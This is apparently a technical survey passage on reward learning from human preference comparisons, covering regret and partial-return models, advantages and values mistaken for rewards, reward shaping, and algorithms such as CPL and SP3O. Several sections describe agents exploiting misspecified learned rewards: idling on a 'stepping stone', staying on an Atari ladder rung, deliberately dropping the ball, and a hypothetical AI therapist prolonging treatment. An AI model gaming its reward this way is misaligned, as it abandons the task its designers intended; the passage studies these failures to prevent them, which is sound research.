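The method adds up these implied rewards over each clip and adjusts $Q$ until the sums fit the labels. It alternates this step with updates that move $V$ toward the value of behaving optimally. The labels would fit equally well if a constant were added to every reward, so the method also penalizes large implied rewards. Without this penalty, the hopping robot's score fell from 74 to 10 on one dataset. Inverse Preference Learning averaged 79.1 for walking and hopping and 79.3 for the robot arm, with less than a tenth of the Preference Transformer's parameters. Both this method and the retuned memoryless reward beat the Preference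 Transformer's published score on five of eight datasets.

Hejna and Sadigh copied the Preference Transformer's scores from the original paper, so only the simpler methods in this comparison got the additional tuning. Many of the differences are small compared with the variation between training runs. They also left out the maze, where the Preference Transformer had its largest lead. Still, the results remove the main reason to think that the human labels for walking and hopping required a memory or unequal weights.

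Kim and colleagues also show that the importance weights in two maze clips rise sharply at events such as a turn toward the goal or a fall. A person could plausibly care about these moments, but nobody checked them against what the labelers had noticed. Different combinations of weights and rewards can give the same score, so a high weight doesn't necessarily show why a labeler made a choice. The same caution applies to methods that use attention to divide credit among the words of a language model's response.

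A more direct test would use known rewards, as the delivery-game study did. Researchers could show people two clips with the same events in a different order, or two clips with the same total reward, one steady and one with a sharp low point. An equally weighted sum predicts indifference in both cases, so a consistent preference would be evidence against it if the clips also started and ended in equally good positions.

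### Peaks and declines before a correction

In *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences*, Wang and Fitzgerald (2026) tested an idea based on the peak-end rule with another kind of feedback, 876 corrections by 120 people who watched a robot arm pick up and place objects and could stop it at any time. One hypothesis was that a person's opinion of the robot's behavior declines steadily until she intervenes. The alternative was that it rises to a peak and then drops. They trained a neural network on the comparisons each hypothesis implies about which of two neighboring moments the person should value more.

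The steady decline fitted better. In the runs that the researchers used to choose their settings, the values learned from it predicted the time of a correction with an average error of 0.94 seconds, compared with 1.11 seconds for the peak and drop. The values from the steady decline were also better for inferring the intended goal. Shuffling the order of the values made the predictions worse for five of the six models tested.

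This is evidence that the course of events affects when people step in, but it doesn't test the peak-end rule. The rule describes how people judge an episode once it is over, whereas these people were reacting while the robot moved. The data also contain only cases in which someone objected to the robot's behavior, which favors finding a decline. The peak hypothesis was also harder to fit, because the program had to estimate when each peak occurred.

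## What is learned when the assumed model is wrong

Most reward-learning programs assume that people judge behavior by partial return, although the choices of untrained players in the delivery game matched regret more closely. A program with the wrong preference model still produces a reward function, because it fits the labels as well as it can. An agent trained on that reward function may behave perfectly or as badly as possible, depending on what the raters judged and whether the program attaches rewards to actions or to states.

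### Advantages fitted as rewards

Suppose a rater judges by regret, but the program assumes she judges by partial return. Both models add up one number per step and use the same logistic rule. The rater's numbers are advantages $A^*$ and the program's are learned rewards $\hat r$, so the program can match her choices perfectly by setting $\hat r = A^*$. As Knox and colleagues point out, the program therefore learns an approximation of the optimal advantage, which the designer mistakes for a reward. In the corridor, where every step has a true reward of −1, the program learns 0 for a step toward the goal and −2 for a step away from it.

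If the program learns the optimal advantage exactly, this mistake does no harm to the final policy. The proof has four steps:

1. No advantage is above 0, so an agent that receives advantages as rewards can never collect a total above 0.
2. Every state offers at least one action with an advantage of 0. An agent that always takes such actions collects exactly 0, so the new value of every state is 0.
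3. The new value of an action is its immediate reward plus the discounted value of what follows, $A^*(s,a) + \gamma \cdot 0 = A^*(s,a)$.
4. The best actions under the new reward are therefore those with an advantage of 0, and these are the optimal actions under the true reward.

The discount factor $\gamma$ disappears in the third step, so its value during training makes no difference. In the earlier choice between a reward of 1 now and 3 two steps later, a rater with a discount factor of 0.9 has an advantage of −1.43 for taking the immediate reward and 0 for waiting. An agent trained on the true rewards with a discount factor of 0.5 would take the immediate reward, but an agent trained on the rater's advantages with the same discount factor would wait, because the advantages already include her weighting of delay.

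Marklund and Van Roy prove a stronger result. If advantages are discounted by the same factor as the true reward, their expected sum under a policy $\pi$ starting from state $s$ is $V^\pi(s) - V^*(s)$. Since $V^*(s)$ is the same for every policy, advantages rank all policies, including suboptimal ones, in the same order as the true reward.

Advantages can also make learning easier, for a reason that goes back to work on reward shaping by Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell in 1999. They showed that a designer can add a bonus to the reward without changing the optimal policies if the bonus has the form

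$$r'(s,a,s') = r(s,a,s') + \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s),$$

where $\Phi$ is any function of the state. The agent receives $\Phi$ when it enters a state and pays it back when it leaves. Without discounting, the bonuses therefore cancel over any loop, and the agent can't profit from going in circles. If $\Phi = V^*$, the average shaped reward for an action is $Q^*(s,a) - V^*(s)$, which is the optimal advantage. In the corridor, a step from 5 to 4 then gives $-1 - 4 + 5 = 0$ and a step from 5 to 6 gives $-1 - 6 + 5 = -2$.

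This is the most complete shaping possible, since the immediate reward alone shows which action is best. Knox and colleagues tested the effect in 100 random grid worlds with Q-learning, a standard algorithm that learns action values by trial and error. It learned faster from advantages than from the true reward, whether the advantages were exact or estimated from 100,000 synthetic labels. But the researchers had tuned the algorithm on ten of the estimated advantage functions, which may have favored the estimated advantages in the comparison. The training is also unnecessary in principle, because an agent could take the action with the highest advantage in each state.

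Knox and colleagues suggest that all this may explain why partial return works so well in practice despite describing people poorly.

### When the best score in a state is not zero

The proof requires the best action in every state to have a score of exactly 0, and a learned approximation rarely meets that condition. One reason is the constant that comparisons of equally long segments leave undetermined. If the program adds $c$ to every score in the corridor, its predictions stay the same, but the agent's incentives may not:

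| Constant $c$ | Step toward the goal | Step away | One step away and one back |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −2 | −2 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | −1.5 | −1 |
| 1.5 | 1.5 | −0.5 | +1 |

With a constant of 0.5, the agent still walks to the goal, because pacing back and forth loses reward. With a constant of 1.5, it can collect 7.5 by walking to the goal from five steps away, or an unlimited amount by pacing forever. In both cases, the highest-scoring action in each state is a step toward the goal, so the error does harm only when the agent adds up the scores.

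The opposite error can ruin a task that should continue indefinitely. If every loop has a negative total reward, an agent without discounting will end the task as soon as it can do so without losing much reward, even if continuing would earn more true reward.

To test whether such loops explain failures, Knox and colleagues compared two agents that used the same learned scores. One maximized the sum of the scores, and the other, a greedy agent, took the highest-scoring action in each state. If any loop has a positive total, the first agent should never finish, so it should do worse than the greedy agent in tasks that ought to end and at least as well in tasks that ought to continue. If every loop has a negative total, the prediction reverses.

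The test covered 1,080 runs in 90 grid worlds with at most ten cells each. The training sets had 10, 100 or 1,000 preferences, the segments had one or two steps, and the labels were noisy or noiseless. The agents performed differently in only 75 runs, and 73 of these differences were in the predicted direction. In the other two, both agents were close to optimal. These results strongly support the explanation, but the researchers had formed their hypothesis by analyzing 90 small grid worlds, apparently the same ones. They also don't know what determines the highest total among the loops, so a designer can't tell in advance whether an agent will get stuck.

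Knox and colleagues tested the role of the best score by subtracting it from every score in the same state, so that the best score became 0. The two agents then performed identically in all 90 grid worlds. They still advise against this correction, because it can do harm if raters actually judge by partial return. In the corridor, such raters would teach the program a reward of −1 for a step in either direction. Subtracting the best score would make both rewards 0 and leave the agent no reason to walk to the goal.

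The remedy they prefer uses the early-ending segments described under partial return, such as W, in which the agent reaches the goal on its first step and gets a fixed reward of 0 on its second. A rater who judges by regret is indifferent between W and X, since neither contains a mistake. If the program gives every step toward the goal the same score $u$, W totals $u + 0$ and X totals $2u$, so the program can predict her indifference only if $u = 0$.

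Knox and colleagues tested the remedy in 30 random grid worlds with three-step segments. Including early-ending segments moved the best scores closer to 0 at every dataset size ($p < 10^{-7}$ with noiseless labels). It also significantly improved performance ($p < 0.0007$) at every size except the smallest, 300 preferences. One caption reports this improvement for the greedy agent, but the main text and an appendix indicate that it was for the agent that maximizes the sum. That makes more sense, because the greedy agent picks the action with the highest score, and a constant can't change which action that is.

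The best scores still did not reach exactly 0. Knox and colleagues warn that even with these segments, agents often learn an arbitrary tendency to seek or avoid the end of a task, so they don't consider it safe to rely on the partial return model.

### Values fitted as rewards

A person who chooses vegetables over ice cream may enjoy vegetables, or she may dislike them and eat them for her health. If she dislikes them, an assistant that assumes she enjoys them will keep serving her vegetables when she would have welcomed a healthier ice cream. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* uses this example to introduce the conflation of reward and value, in which a learned reward function assigns reward to a means as if it were an end.

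The paper proves that this can happen when raters judge by bootstrapped return and the program assumes partial return. Each comparison shows two single steps from the same state $s_0$, one leading to $s_1$ and the other to $s_1'$. The true reward depends only on the state, and so does the learned one. The proof is short:

1. The rater compares $r(s_0) + V(s_1)$ with $r(s_0) + V(s_1')$. The reward for $s_0$ cancels, so her choice depends only on $V(s_1) - V(s_1')$.
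2. The program adds up the rewards of both states in each segment, so it compares $\hat r(s_0) + \hat r(s_1)$ with $\hat r(s_0) + \hat r(s_1')$. Its prediction depends only on $\hat r(s_1) - \hat r(s_1')$.
3. With unlimited data, the program matches her choice probabilities exactly, so these two differences must be equal.
4. If a chain of such comparisons connects all the states, $\hat r$ equals $V$ plus one constant everywhere.

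The program has then learned about the reward only through its effect on value. With longer segments, it learns some mixture of reward and value.

To show how harmful this can be, the paper describes a never-ending task with three states. The agent starts in a common state with a reward of 0. From there it can try to reach a stepping stone, which has a reward of −1, and each attempt succeeds with a small probability $\epsilon$. From the stepping stone it can move to a prize with a large reward $M$, after which it returns to the common state. It can also stay in the common state or on the stepping stone indefinitely. The designer wants the highest average reward per step.

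Let $M = 20$ and $\epsilon = 1/15$. An agent that always moves spends an average of 15 steps in the common state, one on the stepping stone and one at the prize. It collects $-1 + 20 = 19$ in 17 steps, an average of about 1.12 per step, which is the highest possible.

The values measure how much better one state is than another, relative to this average. An agent in the common state waits about 15 steps to reach the stepping stone and falls 1.12 behind the average on each, so the stepping stone is worth $15 \times 1.12 \approx 16.76$ more than the common state. The prize is worth $20 - 1.12 = 18.88$ more than the common state, because the agent collects 20 and returns to the common state one step later. If the common state gets a learned reward of 0, the stepping stone gets 16.76 and the prize gets 18.88.

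The next table compares three policies under the true reward, under these learned rewards, and under a mixture of 87 percent true reward and 13 percent value:

| Policy | True average reward | Average with value as reward | Average with the mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay in the common state | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Always move | 1.12 | 2.10 | 1.24 |
| Go to the stepping stone and stay there | −1 | 16.76 | 1.31 |

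An agent that maximizes the learned reward stays on the stepping stone forever and earns a true average reward of −1, the lowest any policy can get. According to the paper's theorem, any prize above about 1.08 is enough to cause this when $\epsilon = 1/15$.

Even a small share of value in the reward can make the agent perform badly. In the mixture, the stepping stone has a reward of 1.31 and the prize has 19.85, but the agent can collect the smaller reward on every step and the larger one only once in 17 steps. The paper proves that for any fixed share of value, however small, the agent ends up with an average of −1 if the prize is large enough and the chance of reaching the stepping stone is low enough. A rough approximation, which isn't in the paper, is that the agent starts to perform badly once the share exceeds $\epsilon + 1/M$. A share of 1 percent would therefore cause this only in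 a much more extreme task than this one.

The task is vulnerable because the agent can't often visit the state with the high reward, but can spend as much time as it likes in a state with a high value and a low reward. The paper gives the example of an AI therapist that has these incentives and treats people who wash their hands compulsively. Persuading a patient not to wash for a minute is a step toward recovery. If the therapist is trained on a learned reward that is high for that step, and it gets no more reward once a cured patient leaves, it does best by arranging short abstentions forever.

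### Ladders and missed balls in Atari games

*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* cites a real case from *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, by Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018). They trained agents on nine games with rewards learned from comparisons of clips about 1.7 seconds long, and most setups also used recordings of an expert player. The researchers then froze reward functions from successful runs and used them to train new agents from scratch. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, the new agents earned increasing learned reward while their game scores collapsed.

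In Montezuma's Revenge, the agent has to use a ladder to get a key. The agent with the frozen reward stayed on the top rung and never left. In Private Eye, it walked back and forth below a window where a suspect was hiding instead of jumping up to catch him. Both behaviors resemble that of the agent on the stepping stone.

But these agents probably don't show what happens when raters anticipate the future. Ibarz and colleagues took each frozen reward function from the best of several runs, but they had only one run per game with human labels, so the labels appear to have come from a program that compared clips by the game score within each. They attribute the agents' behavior to imprecise timing in the learned reward, which can credit the steps just before an event. A learned reward can therefore treat means as ends even when the assumption about the labels is correct.

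The problem persisted only when the reward was frozen. When labeling continued during training, labels on the agent's new behavior corrected the reward as soon as the agent began to exploit it.

The human labels in the same study provide better evidence about people. The contractors had instructions to judge only the outcome visible in each clip, but in Pong and Breakout they favored hitting the ball, which is a means of scoring, over scoring itself. The agents learned to drop the ball sometimes, because the restart offered an easy hit. More generally, the contractors preferred clips in which the agent seemed to explore in certain directions, and these preferences produced "reward pits" where the agent repeated useless behavior. Mistakes in 5 to 10 percent of the labels also contributed to the poor results in Montezuma's Revenge.

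### Rewards on actions and rewards on states

An agent can maximize exact advantages safely, while exact values can lead it to the worst possible policy. In the three-state task, the two learned functions look like this:

| State and action | True reward | Advantage | Value of the state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common state, stay | 0 | −1.12 | 0 |
| Common state, move | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Stepping stone, stay | −1 | −2.12 | 16.76 |
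| Stepping stone, move | −1 | 0 | 16.76 |
| Prize | 20 | 0 | 18.88 |

An agent that receives advantages as rewards loses 2.12 for every step it stays on the stepping stone, while one that receives values gains 16.76. The difference follows from the shaping formula. Advantages reward an improvement in position once and penalize a decline, so the agent gets no further reward for waiting in a good position. When values are used as rewards, the agent is rewarded again on every step it waits there.

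It might seem that regret is a safe thing for raters to judge and bootstrapped return a dangerous one. But both kinds of rater give the same answers about segments that start in the same state, provided that each action has a certain result and the rater's value estimates are optimal. The same labels can therefore lead to either function, depending on how the program represents reward. Neither paper derives the following comparison, but it follows from their formulas for one-step segments under those two conditions:

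| Segments start in | Rater judges by | Learned reward depends on | What the program learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same state | Regret or bootstrapped return | The state reached | $V^*(s') + c$ |
| The same state | Regret or bootstrapped return | State and action | $A^*(s,a) + k(s)$ |
| Different states | Regret | State and action | $A^*(s,a) + c$ |
| Different states | Bootstrapped return | State and action | $Q^*(s,a) + c$ |

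Here $c$ is a single constant, while $k(s)$ can differ from state to state. If all segments in a comparison start in the same state, the labels show only how the actions there compare with one another. The program can add the same amount to every action in that state without changing a prediction. The advantages fit the labels, but so do many functions that trap the agent. In the three-state task, adding 3 to both actions on the stepping stone and nothing elsewhere gives an average of 0.88 for staying and about 0.18 for always moving.

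Attaching rewards to states removes this freedom, but the learned reward $V^*(s')$ is an especially harmful example of the functions in the second row. It adds 18.88 to the advantage of actions on the stepping stone but only 1.12 to the advantage of actions in the common state.

Comparisons that start in different states determine how the amounts for those states relate to each other. The result now depends on what the raters judge by. If they judge by regret, only one constant remains undetermined, and segments that end early can fix it at 0. If they judge by bootstrapped return, the program learns action values, which again reward the agent for staying on the stepping stone.

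With longer segments, a program that assumes partial return can't match bootstrapped return exactly, and what it learns depends on which pairs the designer shows. Marklund and Van Roy give an example in which one action has a reward of 0 and another has a reward of 0.5. If the designer often pairs a clip in which the first action leads to a state worth 1 with a clip in which the second leads to a state worth −1, the bootstrapped returns are 1 and −0.5, and the program learns that the first action has the higher reward. Other pairs could teach it the opposite even if the raters' wishes and beliefs stayed the same.

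### When the environment changes

Even exact advantages are safe only in the environment for which the rater judged them. Suppose the corridor gains a shortcut, so that an agent at position 6 that steps away from the goal now lands on it. From position 5, the shortcut takes two steps and the old route takes five. Under the true reward of −1 per step, the shortcut scores −2 and the old route −5, so an agent retrained on that reward will take the shortcut. Under the old advantages, each of the shortcut's two steps still scores −2 and the old route scores 0. The agent keeps taking the old route, because the learned function contains the rater's judgment of a route and not her wish to arrive quickly.

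Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe this problem for rewards learned from demonstrations. They call the advantage a "heavily entangled" reward because it measures each action against the best policy for the training environment. A shaped reward $r + \gamma\Phi(T(s,a)) - \Phi(s)$ depends on where the action leads under the training environment's transition rule $T$. If the rule changes, the shaping term no longer matches the state the agent reaches, and Ng, Harada and Russell's guarantee no longer applies.

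The failure depends on attaching the bonus to the action. If the function used the state that the agent reaches, the step from 6 to the goal would score $-1 + 0 + 6 = 5$, and the shortcut would win with a total of 3. Outdated values would then do no harm, because the guarantee holds for any $\Phi$. But a program cannot learn the score of such a step from data that contain no examples of it.

A rater's false belief about the environment has a similar effect. Suppose she judges behavior by regret, but wrongly believes that the grid wraps around at its edges. Using the advantages that her judgments reflect on the real grid then amounts to moving a reward to a changed environment.

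Fu and colleagues propose learning rewards that depend only on the state. They prove that if the true reward also depends only on the state, and the training environment's transitions meet a technical condition, then a learned reward that produces the right policy in that environment will do so under any transition rule. They also prove that a learned reward can produce the right policy under every transition rule only if it depends on the state alone.

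The theorem assumes that the learned reward already produces the right policy in the environment where the program learned it, so it is not enough reason to prefer state-based rewards when learning from comparisons. The value function in the three-state task depends only on the state, yet it does not produce the right policy even in that task.

Their algorithm therefore learns two functions, a reward $g(s)$ and a shaping term $h$, and combines them as $g(s) + \gamma h(s') - h(s)$. If an action taken in a given state always has the same result and the true reward depends only on the state, $g$ recovers the true reward and $h$ the optimal value function, each up to a constant. The designer can then discard $h$ and train a new agent on $g$ in the changed environment. In their experiments, which used demonstrations supplied by a program, agents trained on $g$ behaved optimally or nearly optimally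 after the environment changed, while methods that ignored shaping failed.

Marklund and Van Roy's method makes the same kind of separation for comparisons, but they did not test it by training an agent in a changed environment.

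## Algorithms that learn from judgments of decision quality

A program that scores clips by regret needs the optimal values for every reward function it tries, which in principle means solving the whole task again each time. Methods that learn from judgments of decision quality differ mainly in how they avoid this work.

### Estimating optimal values from prepared policies

Knox and colleagues assumed that the reward is a weighted sum of known features. In the delivery game, these include whether the van enters a brick square or reaches the destination. If $\phi$ lists the features of a step and $w$ their weights, the reward is $\phi \cdot w$.

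For any policy, the program can compute how much of each feature the agent will collect on average from a given state onward. These totals, $\psi^\pi(s)$, are called successor features. They depend on the map and the policy but not on the weights, so the program computes them only once. The value of the policy under any candidate reward function is then $\psi^\pi(s) \cdot w$, and the best value among a set of prepared policies serves as an estimate of the optimal value:

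$$\tilde V(s) = \max_{\pi}\, \psi^\pi(s) \cdot w.$$

Suppose one prepared policy reaches the destination over four brick squares and another over six squares of white road. If the candidate weights are −2 for brick and −1 for white road, the routes total −8 and −6, so the estimated value is −6 before the reward for arriving. If the program changes the weight for brick to −1.2, the first route totals −4.8, which becomes the new estimate, and the program doesn't have to search for a route again. But if a third route crosses three white squares and one brick square, the true value under the original weights is −5, and the estimate stays at −6 unless a prepared policy takes that route.

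The method therefore needs a suitable list of features and a varied set of policies. Knox and colleagues suggest taking policies from human demonstrations, or adding the best policy for the current reward estimate as learning proceeds. During training, the loss repeatedly fell and then spiked, so they kept the reward function with the lowest loss instead of the last one.

They used the method in their test on 100 random grid worlds, where each model learned from labels that matched it. The grids were variants of the delivery game, 5 to 10 squares high and 3 to 15 wide. The table gives the number of grids in which each model led to near-optimal behavior. The paper does not specify whether these counts come from noisy or noiseless labels.

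| Preferences | Regret | Partial return | Only regret | Only partial return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 51 | 41 | 20 | 10 |
| 10 | 66 | 52 | 26 | 12 |
| 30 | 83 | 73 | 17 | 7 |
| 100 | 90 | 80 | 18 | 8 |
| 300 | 97 | 86 | 14 | 3 |
| 1,000 | 95 | 90 | 8 | 3 |
| 3,000 | 96 | 91 | 8 | 3 |

Regret's lead was statistically significant at every size except the smallest. The lead also depended on the segments being short. In a smaller test on 30 grids with noiseless labels, the two models did about equally well when segments had 20 steps. Partial return leaves out what happens outside the segment, and a longer segment leaves less outside it.

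Knox and colleagues also swapped the labels, so that each model learned from choices generated with the other model's formula. Both did worse than with their own labels, but the regret model's performance dropped more. This is probably because the partial return model learns advantages from regret labels, which still lead to good behavior, while no similar effect helps the regret model when it learns from partial return labels. Knox and colleagues don't consider this worrying, since people do not seem to judge by partial return, but it would matter if a designer had trained raters to do so.

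### Acting on the learned advantage

A partial return program recovers approximate advantages from regret labels, so a designer can also treat its output as an advantage $\hat A(s,a)$ from the start and have an agent act greedily on it. This method doesn't require optimal values, features or a second stage of reinforcement learning.

Choosing the highest-scoring action in each state also removes most of the danger in treating an advantage as a reward, even if the scores are off by a different amount in each state. In the task with the stepping stone and the prize, adding 3 to the scores of both actions on the stepping stone trapped an agent that added up its rewards. A greedy agent still leaves the stepping stone, because moving on scores 3 and staying scores 0.88.

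The greedy agent does not plan, however, so it can't find the goal in the corridor if the raters actually judge by partial return. It depends on good scores for every state it enters, whereas an agent with a learned reward function can work out a route on an unfamiliar map.

In large tasks, there can be too many possible actions for the program to compare all their scores. A robot arm, for example, has infinitely many possible movements at each moment. The program could train a separate policy to imitate the best-scoring actions, but the scores may be faulty because they aren't constrained to be the advantages of any reward function.

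### From advantages to probabilities

Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues (2023), including Knox and Niekum, avoided both difficulties in *Contrastive Preference Learning* (CPL) by learning the policy directly from the comparisons. CPL relies on maximum-entropy reinforcement learning, in which the agent receives a bonus of $-\alpha \log \pi(a \mid s)$ on top of the reward for each step. The bonus is larger for less probable actions, which encourages the agent to vary its behavior. The temperature $\alpha$ scales the bonus.

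With this bonus, the advantage and the policy determine each other:

1. In each state, the agent chooses its probabilities to maximize $\sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\,[Q^*(s,a) - \alpha \log \pi(a \mid s)]$.
2. The best choice is $\pi^*(a \mid s) = e^{Q^*(s,a)/\alpha} \big/ \sum_b e^{Q^*(s,b)/\alpha}$.
3. Putting these probabilities back into the first expression gives the value of the state, $V^*(s) = \alpha \log \sum_b e^{Q^*(s,b)/\alpha}$. The denominator in step 2 is therefore $e^{V^*(s)/\alpha}$.
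4. It follows that $\pi^*(a \mid s) = e^{(Q^*(s,a) - V^*(s))/\alpha}$, or $A^*(s,a) = \alpha \log \pi^*(a \mid s)$.

CPL replaces the advantages in the regret model with these log-probabilities. If $\sigma^+$ is the segment that the rater chose and $\sigma^-$ the one she rejected, the loss for the comparison is

$$-\log \frac{e^{S(\sigma^+)}}{e^{S(\sigma^+)} + e^{S(\sigma^-)}}, \qquad S(\sigma) = \sum_t \gamma^t \alpha \log \pi(a_t \mid s_t).$$

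The formula contains no reward and no state value, only the probabilities that the policy gives to the actions in the two clips.

In the corridor, let $\alpha$ and $\gamma$ be 1, and suppose that an untrained policy steps toward the goal with probability 0.6 everywhere. The rater prefers X, which has two steps toward the goal, to Y, which has two steps away. The policy gives the actions in X a joint probability of $0.6^2 = 0.36$ and those in Y a joint probability of $0.4^2 = 0.16$. The predicted probability of her choice is therefore $0.36/(0.36+0.16) = 0.69$, and the loss is 0.37. If training raises the probability of a step toward the goal to 0.8, the predicted probability rises to 0.94 and the loss falls to 0.06. Between X and Z, where both agents walk toward the goal, the prediction stays at 0.5, as it should under the regret model.

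A rater who judges by regret chooses X over Y 98 percent of the time. With unlimited data of this kind, the policy in the example converges to a 0.88 probability of stepping toward the goal. It still sometimes steps away because the algorithm infers from the rater's occasional mistakes that stepping away is only moderately bad. With a lower $\alpha$, the same choices produce a policy that steps toward the goal more often.

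The constant that causes problems for partial return cannot arise here, because the probabilities in each state must add up to 1. Hejna and colleagues also prove that the learned policy $\pi$ is optimal for some reward function, however little data there is. This is because, if the reward is $\alpha \log \pi$, an agent does worse whenever its probabilities differ from those of $\pi$. But this reward function may have little to do with what the rater wants.

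With unlimited comparisons, the learned policy is optimal for the rater's own reward function, because the program must match her odds of preferring one segment to the other in every pair. For any state, $e^{A(s,a)/\alpha}$ summed over all actions is 1 under both her advantages and the learned ones, so summing over the possible last actions removes the last step from the equation. Repeating this leaves only single actions, whose learned advantages must equal hers. The theorem assumes that her choices follow the logistic rule and that the program is given her discount factor, which Hejna and colleagues say would be difficult to communicate in practice.

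It also assumes a slightly odd rater, because in this setting a perfect action can have a negative advantage. If four actions are equally good, the best policy gives each a probability of 0.25, and each has an advantage of $\alpha \log 0.25$. If only one action is possible, its advantage is 0. Suppose a rater compares two forced moves with two equally sound moves, each chosen from four good options. With $\alpha = 1$, the rater would prefer the forced moves 94 percent of the time. At $\alpha = 0.1$ this falls to 57 percent, so a low temperature keeps the model closer to ordinary regret.

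### Keeping the policy near the data

With limited data, the loss can fail to penalize a policy for actions that nobody has judged. Suppose the agent in the corridor can also stand still, but no clip shows it. One policy steps toward the goal with probability 0.6 and away from it with probability 0.4. Another takes those steps with probabilities 0.06 and 0.04 and stands still the other 90% of the time. The ratio between the probabilities of X and Y is the same under both policies, so both have a loss of 0.37.

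Hejna and colleagues therefore multiply the score of the rejected segment by a number $\lambda$ between 0 and 1. At $\lambda = 0.5$, the first policy has a loss of 0.75 and the second a loss of 2.49, because low probabilities now reduce the score of the chosen segment more than that of the rejected one. This regularizer favors policies that take the actions shown in the segments. It also departs from the regret model, because the modified formula no longer describes how the rater chooses.

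### Robot arms and a few human labels

The main tests of CPL used six robot-arm tasks, such as opening a drawer. The researchers trained policies to a success rate of about 50%, recorded 2,500 episodes from each and cut 64-step segments from them. A program then labeled pairs of segments by regret, which it estimated from the action values and policy of an agent trained to succeed every time.

CPL competed with four other methods:

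- Supervised fine-tuning imitated all segments and then only the preferred ones.
- P-IQL learned a reward function with the partial return model and trained a policy on it from the same recordings.
- PPO, a common algorithm for fine-tuning language models, could collect 3.84 million additional steps of experience.
- The last imitated only the best episodes, as ranked by the true reward.

CPL did better than the earlier methods on five of the six tasks when the policy received the robot's state as numbers and the program labeled 10,000 pairs from 20,000 segments. PPO could not consistently beat CPL, even with its extra experience. CPL did better still when the program compared every pair among 2,500 segments. When the policy received camera images instead of numbers, CPL beat P-IQL on four tasks and tied on one with these dense labels. With the sparser labels, the two did about equally well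 on most tasks. CPL trained 2.1 million parameters in 10.2 hours, compared with 9.6 million in 16.5 hours for P-IQL.

The dense setting suits a program better than a person, because 2,500 segments form about 3.1 million pairs. At 3 seconds per answer, a person would need about 2,600 hours to compare every pair. If her answers were consistent, though, she could rank the segments with far fewer comparisons.

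These results show that CPL learns well from labels that match its own assumption, but they don't test whether people choose that way. They are also not clear evidence against assuming partial return. From regret labels, P-IQL learns rewards that approximate advantages, and Hejna and colleagues prove that using exact advantages as rewards would preserve the optimal policy in the maximum-entropy setting too. They even expected regret labels to help P-IQL. CPL's lead therefore probably comes more from its simpler training than from a better description of the rater.

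A smaller experiment used human labels that Kim and colleagues had collected for walking and hopping robots, with 100 or 500 comparisons per dataset. These were too few for CPL, so the researchers first trained a model to predict which of two whole segments a person would choose, then used its predictions to label many more pairs.

| Robot and recordings | P-IQL | Preference Transformer | CPL |
|---|---|---|---|
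| Walking, skilled | 99.9 | 110.2 | 109.2 |
| Walking, mixed | 71.6 | 76.6 | 48.3 |
| Hopping, skilled | 88.6 | 86.7 | 109.1 |
| Hopping, mixed | 60.2 | 78.9 | 72.4 |

CPL did best by a wide margin on one dataset and worst on another. Hejna and colleagues suspect that the labels for the walking robot's mixed recordings did not follow regret, because a single person assigned them using rules planned in advance. But CPL did well on the hopping robot, whose labels also followed written rules. The experiment used only four datasets and many model-generated labels, so it can't show which preference model these labels fit.

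CPL doesn't learn a reward function, so if the environment changes, a designer needs new comparisons to retrain the agent. With a good estimate of the reward, the designer could retrain it without them.

### Who produced the clip

CPL scores an action as though the agent will behave optimally afterwards. *Policy-labeled Preference Learning* (2025) objects that this is not the same as the regret of the agent in the clip. The paper defines negative regret as

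$$Q^\pi(s,a) - V^*(s),$$

where $\pi$ is the policy that produced the segment. This equals the optimal advantage plus $Q^\pi(s,a) - Q^*(s,a)$, the amount that the agent can be expected to lose through its later decisions.

Suppose an agent in the corridor steps from 5 to 4, but under its policy it will need another ten steps on average to reach the goal. The step is optimal, so its optimal advantage is 0, but its negative regret is $(-1 - 10) - (-5) = -6$. If a better agent takes the same step and then walks straight to the goal, the negative regret is 0.

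A program that ignores this difference can mistake a segment from a poor policy for optimal behavior, an error the paper calls likelihood mismatch. The risk is greatest when chance affects the results. A car that slides off the road may have had a bad driver, or a good one on ice, and knowing who was driving helps distinguish the two cases. The proposed method therefore labels each segment with the policy that produced it.

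This information is easy to keep when the designer's own agents produce the clips, but recordings from people or unknown programs may lack it. A rater also has more to do under this model, because she has to compare what this particular agent would go on to achieve with what the best agent could achieve. The driving experiment by Dandekar and colleagues offers only weak evidence that people's choices depend on such expectations.

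*A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) builds on this approach and argues that regret is a sound objective even when chance plays no part. It replaces the entropy bonus with a penalty for moving away from a reference policy, which is standard in training language models.

### Comparing the agent's own prospects

SP3O is the method that Assmus and colleagues built on their preference model, which lies between partial return and regret. The rater only has to forecast how the agent she is watching will continue. The method learns neither a reward function nor a value function. Each round has four steps:

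1. The current policy produces recordings, and the program cuts them into segments and pairs them.
2. Several raters judge each pair. If 40 of 50 prefer the first segment, the program reverses the logistic rule and infers a difference of $D = \log(0.8/0.2) = 1.39$ between the two scores.
3. The program makes the actions in the first segment more probable, in proportion to $D$. It also uses the pair in reverse order, with $D = -1.39$, which makes the actions in the second segment less probable.
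4. It repeats step 3 a few times with the same answers. Each time, it corrects for the fact that an older policy produced the clips, and limits how far the new policy can move from that one.

Assmus and colleagues prove that comparing segments changes the policy in the same direction, on average, as comparing whole runs. They treat each segment as a short task in which the reward at the last step is the total reward the agent can still expect. If this expected total is estimated correctly and the segments come from the current policy, each action has the same value in the short task as in the full one, and the agent visits each state equally often in both. The gradients then differ only by the factor $1/(1-\gamma^L)$, where $L$ is the length of a segment.

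However, the method needs new answers throughout training, because each answer describes the prospects of the current policy, which keeps changing. In the simulated robot tasks, each of 100 rounds used 2,250 pairs of 20-step segments, as much video as 45 pairs of full 1,000-step runs. The simulated rater judged each pair 50 times, giving about 11 million answers in total. Assmus and colleagues acknowledge that the method needs a lot of feedback and suggest getting it from rules, another AI system or a model of the rater's preferences.

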